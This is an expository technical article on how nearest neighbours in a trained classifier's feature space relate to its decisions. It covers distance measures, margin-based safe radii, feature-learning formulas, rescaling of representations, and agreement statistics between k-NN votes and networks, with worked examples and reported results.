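# Nearest neighbours in the feature spaces of trained networks, and what they reveal about the networks' decisions

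## Features, distances and three things neighbours might tell us

A neural-network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from labelled examples, its training data. Each layer of the network converts the input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers give a point on a page, and 4,000 numbers give a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Inputs of the same class tend to land close together in these spaces, so the training examples nearest to a new input, its nearest neighbours, often belong to the class the network assigns to it.

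Classifying by resemblance is much older than neural networks. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it to the *Book of Optics*, in which the eleventh-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Mathematical analysis began with two unpublished reports by Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given enough data, copying the label of the nearest example errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. These results concern neighbours in whatever space the user picks, whereas a trained network supplies its own space.

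### From input to class score

Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The list that a layer produces for one input is that input's representation, or feature vector, at that layer.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network with the usual arrangement. It has eight layers with weights, starting with five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two layers of 4,096 units and a final layer with one output for each of 1,000 classes. The network takes in an image as about 150,000 pixel values and represents it as 4,096 numbers in the penultimate layer, the last one before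 the class scores.

The final layer is linear. For each class c it holds a list of weights w and a constant b, and from the penultimate representation h it computes a score called a logit:

z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with three classes whose logits are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, which softmax converts to about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001. The network chooses the class with the largest logit, and its margin over a rival class is the difference between their logits, which is 1.9 for the runner-up in this example. The final layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so the earlier layers must already have moved the classes to places where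 such boundaries can separate them.

### Two ways to measure distance

The Euclidean distance between two representations is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. It equals one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

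Cosine distance is not a metric, as Schubert (2021) points out in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For three vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.29, but the direct distance from first to last is 1. Many fast search programs use the triangle inequality to skip candidates, so with cosine distance they can skip a true neighbour.

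The defect does not affect the ranking of neighbours once every vector has length one. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, which is twice their cosine distance. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) concludes that both measures then return the same k nearest neighbours.

A harder problem is that a network's outputs do not determine the distances between its representations. Doubling the first entry of every penultimate representation and halving the final-layer weights that multiply it leaves every logit unchanged but alters the distances and angles. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus made a similar point about recommender systems in 2024 and warned against cosine similarity. Bouhsine replies that this freedom to rescale disappears if training holds the vectors to unit length, but concedes that rescaling them to unit length afterwards does not undo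 the distortion. Ordinary classifiers are trained without that constraint, so whether their feature distances mean anything depends on what training happens to produce, and only tests can establish it.

### Three rules applied to one query

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) vote finds the k training points closest to a query and returns their most common label. The nearest-class-centre rule averages the representations of each class and returns the class whose average is closest. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the representations at some layer while the network's weights stay frozen. A k-NN vote can also serve as a probe. Agreement is the share of inputs on which a probe and the network give the same label, right or wrong, so it is not a measure of either one's accuracy.

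Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image. Four training cats are at (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and four training dogs are at (5, 1), (5, 3), (9, 1) and (9, 3). A new image is at (4.2, 2). We use the linear probe whose boundary is as far as possible from the closest training examples on either side. Its boundary is the line x = 4, where x is the first coordinate, and its logits are x − 4 for dog and 4 − x for cat.

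| Rule | Calculation for the query (4.2, 2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN vote, k = 3 | One cat at distance 1.20, two dogs at 1.28 | Dog |
| Nearest class centre | Cat centre (2, 2) at 2.2, dog centre (7, 2) at 2.8 | Cat |
| Linear probe | Logits 0.2 for dog and −0.2 for cat | Dog, with softmax probability 0.60 |

With k = 1, the vote would return cat. With cosine distance, the nearest neighbour would be the cat at (2, 1), which is joint fourth by Euclidean distance.

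If the dogs move to (6, 2), (7, 1), (7, 3) and (8, 2), their average is still (7, 2), but they form as tight a group as the cats. The probe's boundary shifts to 4.5, the three nearest neighbours are two cats and a dog, and all three rules return cat. The rules disagreed in the first arrangement because the dogs were spread out and an average doesn't reflect spread. How closely a neighbour vote tracks a linear layer therefore depends on the shape of the classes in feature space, which training controls.

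### Why pixels are a poor guide

All of these rules could be applied to raw pixels, but they would give poor results. Pixel distance compares two images position by position and adds up the differences in brightness and colour. Li and colleagues show the weakness with a portrait and three altered copies: one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

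The nearest image by pixel difference can show an unrelated object. Course notes hosted by Seoul National University show ten test images from CIFAR-10 beside their closest training images by this measure. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Only about three of the ten matches belong to the right class, and a horse's head is matched with a red car. Ten examples are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

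Training a classifier changes which images are close together in its feature space. A network trained to give the same label to a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa tends to suppress the background and keep whatever separates dogs from the other classes. Distances between images therefore depend on the task. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to keep two breeds of dog apart, so a short distance between two dogs in its feature space is weak evidence that they look alike to a person.

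### From explanation by example to trained distances

Rich Caruana and colleagues used learned features in this way in 1999, with a network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), the method recorded the hidden-layer activations for a new patient, computed their Euclidean distance to those of every training patient, and showed the doctor the closest cases as an explanation. The 1999 paper gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users.

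A group in South Korea developed a related scheme in the same year but measured distance between the inputs themselves. In one version, Shin and Park set each input feature to zero in turn, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and gave the influential features more weight in the search for neighbours. In the mid-2000s, Irish researchers computed such weights afresh around each query and questioned whether the nearest case is the best one to show. A patient closer to the borderline who received the same diagnosis can be stronger support, since a diagnosis that holds in the more doubtful case should also hold in the clearer one. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) reported that simply supplying the nearest neighbour had shortcomings as an explanation.

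Metric learning, a separate line of work, trained for distance directly. In 2004 Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, set out to learn a linear map A of the inputs under which k-NN would work well. The number of errors a k-NN vote makes jumps abruptly as A changes, which defeats training by small steps, so they replaced the vote with a lottery. Point i picks point j as its neighbour with probability

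pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / (sum of exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²) over all k other than i)

and takes j's label. This is a softmax over negative squared distances. Training raises the expected number of points that draw a neighbour of their own class. On six small datasets the learned distance gave test accuracy equal to or better than plain Euclidean distance and the other distances in the comparison. The paper noted that a neural network could take the place of the linear map.

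Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a deep network on that principle at very large scale, with more than 100 million face images of about 8 million people. The network maps each face to 128 numbers, rescaled to length one. Training uses triplets made of an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else, and it minimises

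max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.2)

where f(a) is the network's output for a. The penalty vanishes once the stranger is farther from the anchor than the matching face by at least 0.2 in squared distance. Deciding whether two photographs show one person then takes only a threshold on their distance, and FaceNet got 99.63% of such decisions right on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test.

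Earlier face systems had trained an ordinary classifier on a list of known people and reused an intermediate layer to compare the faces of people not on the list. Schroff and colleagues objected that this training did not ensure good distances. The distances were often good anyway. One such system, which combined three networks and a further classifier trained on their distances, had reached 97.35% on the same test. Krizhevsky and colleagues had also printed five test images beside the training images closest to them in the last hidden layer. The neighbours mostly showed the same kind of object, often in another pose, although the training objective contained no term for distance. Later researchers made the stronger claim that classifiers approximate a k-NN vote on their own features.

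### Prediction, reliability and explanation

Calling a network's nearest neighbours "informative" can mean three things. One is that the neighbours' labels predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. Agreement between the labels and the output measures this. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning*, evaluated explanatory cases this way, by checking whether the retrieved neighbours matched the network's predictions.

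Reliability concerns whether to believe the output. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes how often a model is right from which examples it is right about, and neighbours could help with the second. In the first arrangement of cats and dogs, an image at (30, 2) gets a dog logit of 26 and a softmax probability of almost exactly 1. Its three nearest neighbours are all dogs, so they predict the output correctly. But the closest is 21 units away, farther than any two training points are from each other. At that distance, the image is probably out-of-distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain, which the softmax probability alone would not show.

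Close neighbours can mislead even when they predict a model's output well. Lipton recounts a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A new asthmatic patient's neighbours in such a model would plausibly be earlier asthmatic patients who survived, and they would predict the low-risk output well. A hospital that relied on them to decide who needs urgent care would withhold from new patients the treatment that had kept the earlier ones alive.

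The third sense, explanation, is about what produced the output. One workable test is to retrain without certain examples and see whether the output changes. Keane and Kenny show a network that misread a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its nearest training images were 0s that look like 6s. They conclude that the network erred because the query resembles those images. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and retraining without those images would test it.

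In a k-NN classifier, the neighbours drive the prediction, as Chen and Shah note, because the program looks them up and counts their labels. In a trained network, by contrast, the training examples affect a new output only through the weights, and the examples that most influenced those weights need not be the ones closest to the query.

The cats and dogs show how much the two can differ. In the first arrangement, the two nearest neighbours of a query at (9, 2) are the dogs at (9, 1) and (9, 3), each at distance 1, and they correctly predict the probe's answer. If we delete both and refit the probe, the boundary stays at 4 and the query's dog logit stays at 5, because only the examples nearest the boundary fix its position. If we instead delete the dogs at (5, 1) and (5, 3), which are more than four units from the query, the boundary moves to 6 and the dog logit drops from 5 to 1. A probe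 trained for a limited time on the softmax probabilities would give every example some influence, so the difference would be less sharp, but examples near the boundary would still tend to have more influence than those far behind it.

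## How a linear last layer ties distance to decision

The final layer of a classifier computes its logits from the penultimate representation alone. Because each logit is a weighted sum, we can calculate how far a representation must move before the label can change.

### A safe radius around each point

Take a representation h that the network assigns to class a, and a rival class b. The margin of a over b is

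m(h) = z(a) − z(b) = (w(a) − w(b)) · h + constant

where the constant is the difference between the constants of the two classes. It cancels when we compare h with another representation h′, so the margin changes by (w(a) − w(b)) · (h′ − h). A dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives

|m(h′) − m(h)| ≤ ‖w(a) − w(b)‖ × ‖h′ − h‖

The label can change from a to b only if the margin m(h) between their scores falls to zero, which requires moving the feature vector h by at least m(h) / ‖w(a) − w(b)‖. If r is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes, every point closer to h than r gets the label a. No larger radius guarantees this in general, because moving h a distance r straight towards the nearest boundary produces an exact tie.

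Suppose there are two classes with weights w(a) = (1, 0) and w(b) = (−1, 0), both constants are zero, and the query is at (1, 0). The logits are 1 and −1, so the margin is 2. The weight difference is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the safe radius is 2/2 = 1. If we add a third class with weights (0, 1) and constant zero, its logit at the query is 0. Class a's margin over it is 1 and the weight difference has length 1.41, so the safe radius shrinks to 1/1.41 = 0.71.

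The radius r concerns the labels the network gives, whereas a k-NN vote counts the labels in the training data. If the k nearest training points all lie within r of the query and the network classifies them all correctly, these labels are the same, so the vote must agree with the network's prediction for the query.

In the first arrangement of cats and dogs, the query at (4.2, 2) had a margin of 0.4 and therefore a safe radius of 0.2. Its nearest training point was 1.2 away, so the vote and the probe were not guaranteed to agree, and with k = 1 the vote returned cat while the probe returned dog. The image at (30, 2) had a margin of 52 and a radius of 26, which includes its three nearest neighbours. The vote and the probe are certain to agree there even though the image is probably out-of-distribution, so a large radius is not a reason to trust the output.

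When all the constants are zero, a similar result holds for cosine distance. The label then depends only on the direction of h, and every vector whose angle to h is less than 90 degrees and has a sine below r / ‖h‖ gets the same label as h.

### How training moves points away from the boundaries

An untrained network has safe radii too, but its training points may lie close to a boundary or on the wrong side of one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability p(y) of the correct class y. The derivative of this loss with respect to a logit is p(c) for each wrong class c and p(y) − 1 for the correct one, as *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) derives. Multiplying each derivative by the weights of its class gives the gradient with respect to h. If h were free to move, a descent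 step of size η would shift it by

η × [(1 − p(y)) w(y) − sum of p(c) w(c) over the wrong classes c]

*Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) calls the first term a pull towards the correct class's weight vector and the second a push away from the others. Since the probabilities sum to one, the same step is η times the sum of p(c) (w(y) − w(c)). Each difference w(y) − w(c) is perpendicular to the boundary between y and c and points towards y's side, and the most probable wrong classes get the most weight in the sum.

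With only the original two classes, the query at (1, 0), whose correct class is a, has p(b) = 0.12. A gradient step with step size 1 moves it to (1.24, 0), which increases its safe radius from 1 to 1.24. A training point of class a that starts on the wrong side of the boundary, at (−0.5, 0), has p(b) = 0.73, and the same step moves it across to (0.96, 0). *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) interprets each logit as a negative distance to a class. Under this interpretation, a step shortens the distance to the correct class and lengthens the distance to each other class in proportion to that other class's probability.

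Real training moves representations indirectly, by changing the weights of earlier layers, so the representations of many inputs shift at once. New inputs that resemble the training examples will often shift with them, though the gradient argument does not prove this. The final-layer weights also move towards the features of their own class. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* argues that, when every class has the same number of examples, this pull and push produces the late-training geometry in which the linear and nearest-class-centre rules coincide.

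Margins can grow while the radii stay the same. For example, doubling all the final-layer weights and constants doubles both the margins and the weight differences, which leaves the radii unchanged. The radii depend on the direction of the weights, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows what that direction converges to for a linear classifier on fixed features that flat boundaries can separate. Under gradient descent with small enough steps, the weights and all the training margins grow without limit, while the direction of the weights converges to that of a support vector machine, the classifier with the largest margins for a given size of weights. For two classes, its boundary lies as far as possible from the closest training points, which is the rule we used for the cats and dogs. In a deep network the features also change during training, so the theorem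 describes only the last layer's part in training.

### Stretching the directions that matter to the output

Which inputs land close together depends on the earlier layers. When a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the squared distance between two inputs x and z becomes

‖Wx − Wz‖² = (x − z)ᵀ WᵀW (x − z)

so the matrix WᵀW determines which directions the layer stretches and which it shrinks. Neighbourhood Components Analysis trained such a map for the benefit of k-NN. An ordinary classifier has no such aim, but it may arrive at a useful map anyway.

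*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022; the work appeared in *Science* in 2024) proposes that WᵀW becomes proportional to the average gradient outer product. This is the average of the matrix ggᵀ over the training examples, where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. The entries of g are the rates at which the output changes along each input coordinate, and the entries of ggᵀ are the products of all pairs of entries in g.

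If we use ggᵀ to measure distance, the squared distance between x and z is (g · (x − z))², the square of the change in output that the gradient predicts between them, so two inputs are close when this predicted change is small. In the two-class example, the margin is twice the first coordinate, so g is (2, 0) everywhere and the second coordinate doesn't affect the distance. The point (1, 0.8) is at distance 0 from the query, and (−0.5, 0) is at distance 3.

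Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the formula on networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97.

The stretched directions may not be the ones a person would choose. In one experiment, the group put a small gold star in the corner of every truck picture and a black star in the corner of every plane picture, and the first layer came to rely on the star alone. A network trained to detect lipstick relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered its accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. In such a feature space, the neighbours of a woman wearing lipstick may be women with similar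 eyes. Their labels would predict the network's output well, but a person who looked to their lips for an explanation would be misled.

Another experiment with stars shows that a network can fit its training data before its distances become useful for new inputs. The network reached nearly 100% training accuracy on 553 pictures of planes and trucks, while its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. The first layer stretched the star's pixels only with further training, and test accuracy then rose to 99.38%.

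Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the formula in a kernel machine, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Their recursive feature machine starts with ordinary distance, fits a predictor, computes its average gradient outer product, uses that matrix to define a new distance, and repeats. The gradient-based distance improved average accuracy on the 121 tabular tasks to 85.37%, from 83.76% for the same kind of machine with a fixed distance. Neural networks averaged 79.37%. By October 2026 researchers had also applied these machines to monitoring and steering AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026).

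The formula itself is less secure. Its proofs cover special cases, such as a single training example, a single training step, or layers trained one at a time under simplifying assumptions. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved that in a network of L purely linear layers, with suitably matched starting weights, the first layer's WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. The directions are the same, but a deeper network stretches them less unevenly than the original formula predicts. They also gave a small counterexample with a nonlinear layer, a two-unit network that adds the positive parts of two inputs. Its WᵀW treats the inputs separately and equally, while its average gradient outer product mixes them, and no power of the average gradient outer product is proportional to WᵀW.

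A sharper challenge came from a group that included Mikhail Belkin, one of the formula's original proposers. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, started from weight decay, a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights. When training has converged, the pull of the penalty and the pull of the loss on W cancel exactly. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives

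WᵀW = −(1 / nλ) × sum of (loss gradient at x)(x)ᵀ over the n training examples

where x is the input to the layer. This must hold at convergence, and in five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 it generally matched the weights better than the older formula did. The group then built a case to separate the two. The target was 0.02 x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs were the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so the average gradient outer product is concentrated there, but the network needs its larger weights for x₃ and x₄. The new formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the trained WᵀW, and the old one less than 0.068.

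The new formula matches the weights poorly until near the end of training. Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that it usually agrees with the average gradient outer product because both weight pairs of examples by similar measures of closeness. The average gradient outer product is best taken as a good description of many trained networks, with known exceptions. This makes it plausible that feature distance follows the output, but does not determine the distances.

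### The same decisions with different neighbours

A network's decisions do not determine the distances between its representations, as the rescaling of one coordinate in the previous section showed. More generally, if we multiply every penultimate representation by an invertible matrix D and the final-layer weight matrix by D⁻¹, then D and D⁻¹ cancel and every logit stays the same, even though the distances can change.

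We can see the effect on neighbours by taking the earlier query at (1, 0) and two training points, (1, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0). If we multiply the second coordinate by ten, dividing its weights by ten leaves them unchanged, because they are zero.

| Training point | Network's label | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | a | 0.8 | 8 |
| (−0.5, 0) | b | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The network still assigns the query to class a, but the query's nearest neighbour now belongs to class b. The safe radius is still 1 and the bound still holds, but the neighbour that was inside the ball is now outside it. Cosine distance keeps the original order in this example (0.88 against 2), although other transformations can reverse that order.

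Such a change is possible in ordinary networks. Where a layer replaces negative values with zero, multiplying one unit's incoming weights and bias by ten multiplies its output by ten, and the next layer can undo this by dividing its weights on that output by ten. A general matrix D, which mixes coordinates, would usually need an extra linear layer.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such matrices into small trained networks, including a convolutional network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. All of that network's predictions stayed the same, but its lists of ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity changed. The average overlap between the old and new lists was 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all distinct neighbours in the two lists), which corresponds to keeping about 8.4 of the ten neighbours. With a matrix that stretched some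 directions twenty times as much as others, the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of images. Because Cain chose these matrices, the figures show how much neighbours can change while predictions stay the same, but they don't measure how much distortion training causes. Cain also didn't count how often the replacement neighbour belonged to another class, which is what would matter for a k-NN vote.

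Distances built from gradients avoid the problem because when D transforms the features, the inverse of D transforms the gradients, and g · (h − h′) keeps its value. In both versions of the example, (1, 0.8) is at distance 0 from the query. But at the last layer such a distance compares only the logits, so it can tell us little beyond what the outputs show.

Cain also suggests fixing the coordinates by whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening makes distances comparable between equivalent networks. But it also inflates directions along which the features barely vary, whether or not the decision uses them, so it could harm a neighbour vote as easily as help it. The choice matters more in language models, where a few dominant directions can determine cosine similarity.

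### What weight decay settles

The choice of penalty during training can remove some of this freedom. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices, one can stretch the coordinates of one and shrink those of the other to match. This changes the cosine similarities between items but not the penalty or the predictions. In an extreme case, one such scaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero.

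Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three scalings of the same solution gave very different similarities between items. When the penalty applied to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution was unique apart from rotations, which leave distances and angles unchanged. They left open whether this unique solution gives the best similarities.

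A coordinate with one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v shows why weight decay has this effect. Stretching the coordinate by a factor s changes the weights to su and v/s. Their product stays the same, but the penalty s²u² + v²/s² is smallest when the two weights have equal size. In the running example, the outgoing weights on the second coordinate are zero, so the penalty keeps falling as s shrinks. Weight decay would therefore shrink that coordinate towards zero, and (1, 0.8) would become the query's nearest neighbour again.

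Tansley and colleagues cite a more general result from 2024 for two adjacent layers with no nonlinear step between them. The mismatch between the layers' scales shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where λ is the weight decay and t is training time. Without weight decay, the initial mismatch persists, so the distances keep a trace of the random initial weights. With a weight decay of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent still needs 50,000 steps to reduce the mismatch to 37% of its initial value.

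Deep networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values. Bouhsine defends cosine similarity for networks trained on unit-length vectors, but concedes that dropout, batch normalisation and weight decay each implicitly set a scaling at every layer, and that their combined effect is opaque. Steck and colleagues expected deep models to have similar problems or worse.

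### Distant points with one label, similar images with two

Any point within the safe radius of a query gets the query's label, but points far outside it may get that label too. In the two-class example, (1, 100) gets the same logits as the query at (1, 0). The region that a linear layer assigns to one class is convex, so if two representations get the same label, every point on the straight line between them does too. The region has flat sides and can extend without limit, whereas the safe ball around a point reaches only to the nearest side. A large feature distance is therefore weak evidence that two inputs will get different labels.

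The other gap is between the input and the features. If the earlier layers never multiply a distance by more than K, any change to the input smaller than r / K leaves the decision unchanged. But K can be very large in a deep network, so a change too small to see can move an image's representation out of the ball.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close the boundaries lie to real images. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image, an optimiser searched for the smallest pixel change that would alter the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They compared a network with ordinary training to one with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data. The table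 gives the accuracy they reported after a step in the direction of the closest boundary, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Length of the step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% |

These percentages appear to be each network's overall accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their label. If so, a step of 0.1 changed the ordinary network's label for 46 of the 100 images, and a step of 0.25 changed it for 98. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a step of 0.1 spread evenly over them would change each by less than half a level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

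The boundary is close in several directions, not just one that the optimiser happened to find. Even along the tenth direction, a step of 0.25 cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 10.48%, and the distance to the boundary grew smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added more directions. Since the search is approximate, the true boundary may be closer. The training method affected the distances far more than the choice between two architectures did. On handwritten digits the boundaries were farther away, but a step of 2 still cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.77%, compared with 68.99% after adversarial training.

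Paiton and colleagues measured distances between images in pixel space, and the margin bound connects these to distances in feature space. If altering an image changes the label the network gives it, the image must have moved at least r in feature space, however little its pixels changed. An altered picture of a dog may therefore have cats as its nearest neighbours in feature space, even though its nearest neighbour in pixel space is the original picture. The network would then wrongly label the picture a cat, matching the labels of its neighbours in feature space.

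## Comparing a network's decisions with a nearest-neighbour vote on its own features

The margin bound guarantees that a neighbour vote matches the network only when the neighbours lie within the safe radius and the network classifies them correctly. In 2018, Gilad Cohen, Guillermo Sapiro and Raja Giryes tested how often the two match in practice. They used three networks of very different depth: a small perceptron, with only fully connected layers; LeNet, an early convolutional network; and Wide-ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. They used data from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

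They fitted three classical classifiers to each trained network's representations: a k-NN vote with k = 30, a support vector machine and logistic regression. The k-NN vote stores every training example, so they used it as their model of pure memorisation. Logistic regression is a linear layer with a softmax, much like the network's own last layer.

Their main measure, P_SAME, is what we have called agreement. They also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole lists of class probabilities, p and q:

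KL(p, q) = sum of p(c) × log(p(c) / q(c)) over the classes c

The divergence is zero only when the two lists of probabilities are identical, so it can detect differences that P_SAME misses. For example, if there are two classes and one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.51, they agree on the label, but the divergence between them is 0.62.

Agreement between the k-NN vote and the network approached 100% for Wide-ResNet, the deepest of the three. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes then trained networks on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. On new images, the two linear classifiers still behaved much like the network, but the k-NN vote no longer did. They repeated the comparison at earlier layers and found memorisation only in the last layers. They interpreted k-NN-like behaviour on new data as a sign that a network generalises, and conjectured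 that a network that generalises learns a metric and then in effect looks up neighbours.

The random-label result counts against a literal reading of that conjecture. The last layer does the same arithmetic whatever the labels were, so if that arithmetic amounted to a look-up, the network's decisions should still have matched the vote after training on random labels. The last layer also stores far less than a look-up would use: for CIFAR-10, the last layer of Wide-ResNet 28-10 holds 6,410 numbers, while a k-NN vote on its features uses 50,000 stored vectors of 640 numbers each. A more modest explanation for the match is that successful training gathers each class into a tight group. In the second arrangement of cats and dogs, where both classes were tight, the linear probe, the class centres and the vote all gave the same answer, although only the vote looked up neighbours.

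### The agreement that accuracy guarantees

High agreement between two accurate classifiers follows partly from their accuracy alone. If their accuracies are p and q, their errors together cover at most (1 − p) + (1 − q) of the inputs. Both are right on the rest, so they agree on at least p + q − 1 of the inputs. Wide-ResNet 28-10 gets about 96% of CIFAR-10 test images right, so any other classifier with that accuracy agrees with it on at least 92% of them, however it works.

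Chance adds a little more. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the rate at which two classifiers with independent errors are both right or both wrong:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The agreement expected by chance is 90.5% for two classifiers with 95% accuracy, and 92.3% for two with 96%. The formula counts two different wrong labels as a match, so it slightly overstates chance agreement when there are more than two classes.

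Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 named after a different Cohen, measures how far the observed rate exceeds this expected one:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for two classifiers of equal accuracy, kappa is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce their observed agreement, if it gave the rest independently. If two classifiers with 96% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 98% of inputs, kappa is 0.74.

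Kappa has weaknesses when accuracy is high. It is undefined if both classifiers are perfect, and zero if exactly one is, however good the other. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also warns that the two classifiers' accuracies limit the values kappa can take. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. And when kappa is calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong, it does not show whether two classifiers made the same mistake.

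Independence is also too easy a baseline, because some images are hard for every classifier. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) conjectured, with experimental support, that two networks of the same type that are trained separately on data from the same source, and fit their training labels perfectly, agree about as often as each is correct. Two such networks with 96% accuracy would agree on about 96% of new inputs, although neither has access to the other's features. They could give the same wrong answer on at most half of their errors, since otherwise they would disagree on fewer than 4% of inputs.

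A neighbour vote on the network's own features should beat that figure if it captures anything particular to the network. The random-label experiment avoids the problem in another way, because accuracy on new images is close to 10% with ten classes. This makes p + q − 1 negative, so it does not guarantee any agreement. The match with the linear classifiers in that experiment is therefore harder to dismiss than the near-100% match with k-NN on ordinary data.

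### Does the vote repeat the network's mistakes?

Agreement on the network's errors is better evidence, because two accurate classifiers need not make the same errors. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, report figures from which we can calculate a minimum for this agreement. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and compared its labels with those from a k-NN vote in the penultimate layer, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences. They also tested images that an attack had altered to cause errors, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives the agreement they found.

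| Data and training | Original images, k = 1 | Original images, k = 100 | Attacked images, k = 1 | Attacked images, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.54% | 98.39% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 76.56% | 87.74% | 67.95% | 83.04% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 74.83% | 81.02% | 96.27% | 98.03% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 48.18% | 63.73% | 40.65% | 60.19% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 92.87%, so it misclassified 7.13% of the original images. The vote with k = 100 differed from the network on 1.61% of the images. Even if all those differences fell on the network's errors, the vote gave the same wrong label on the other 5.52% of images, so it shared at least 77% of the network's errors. That is well above the half that two separately trained networks could share under Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture. For this network, the neighbours' labels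 therefore predict the output even where it is wrong.

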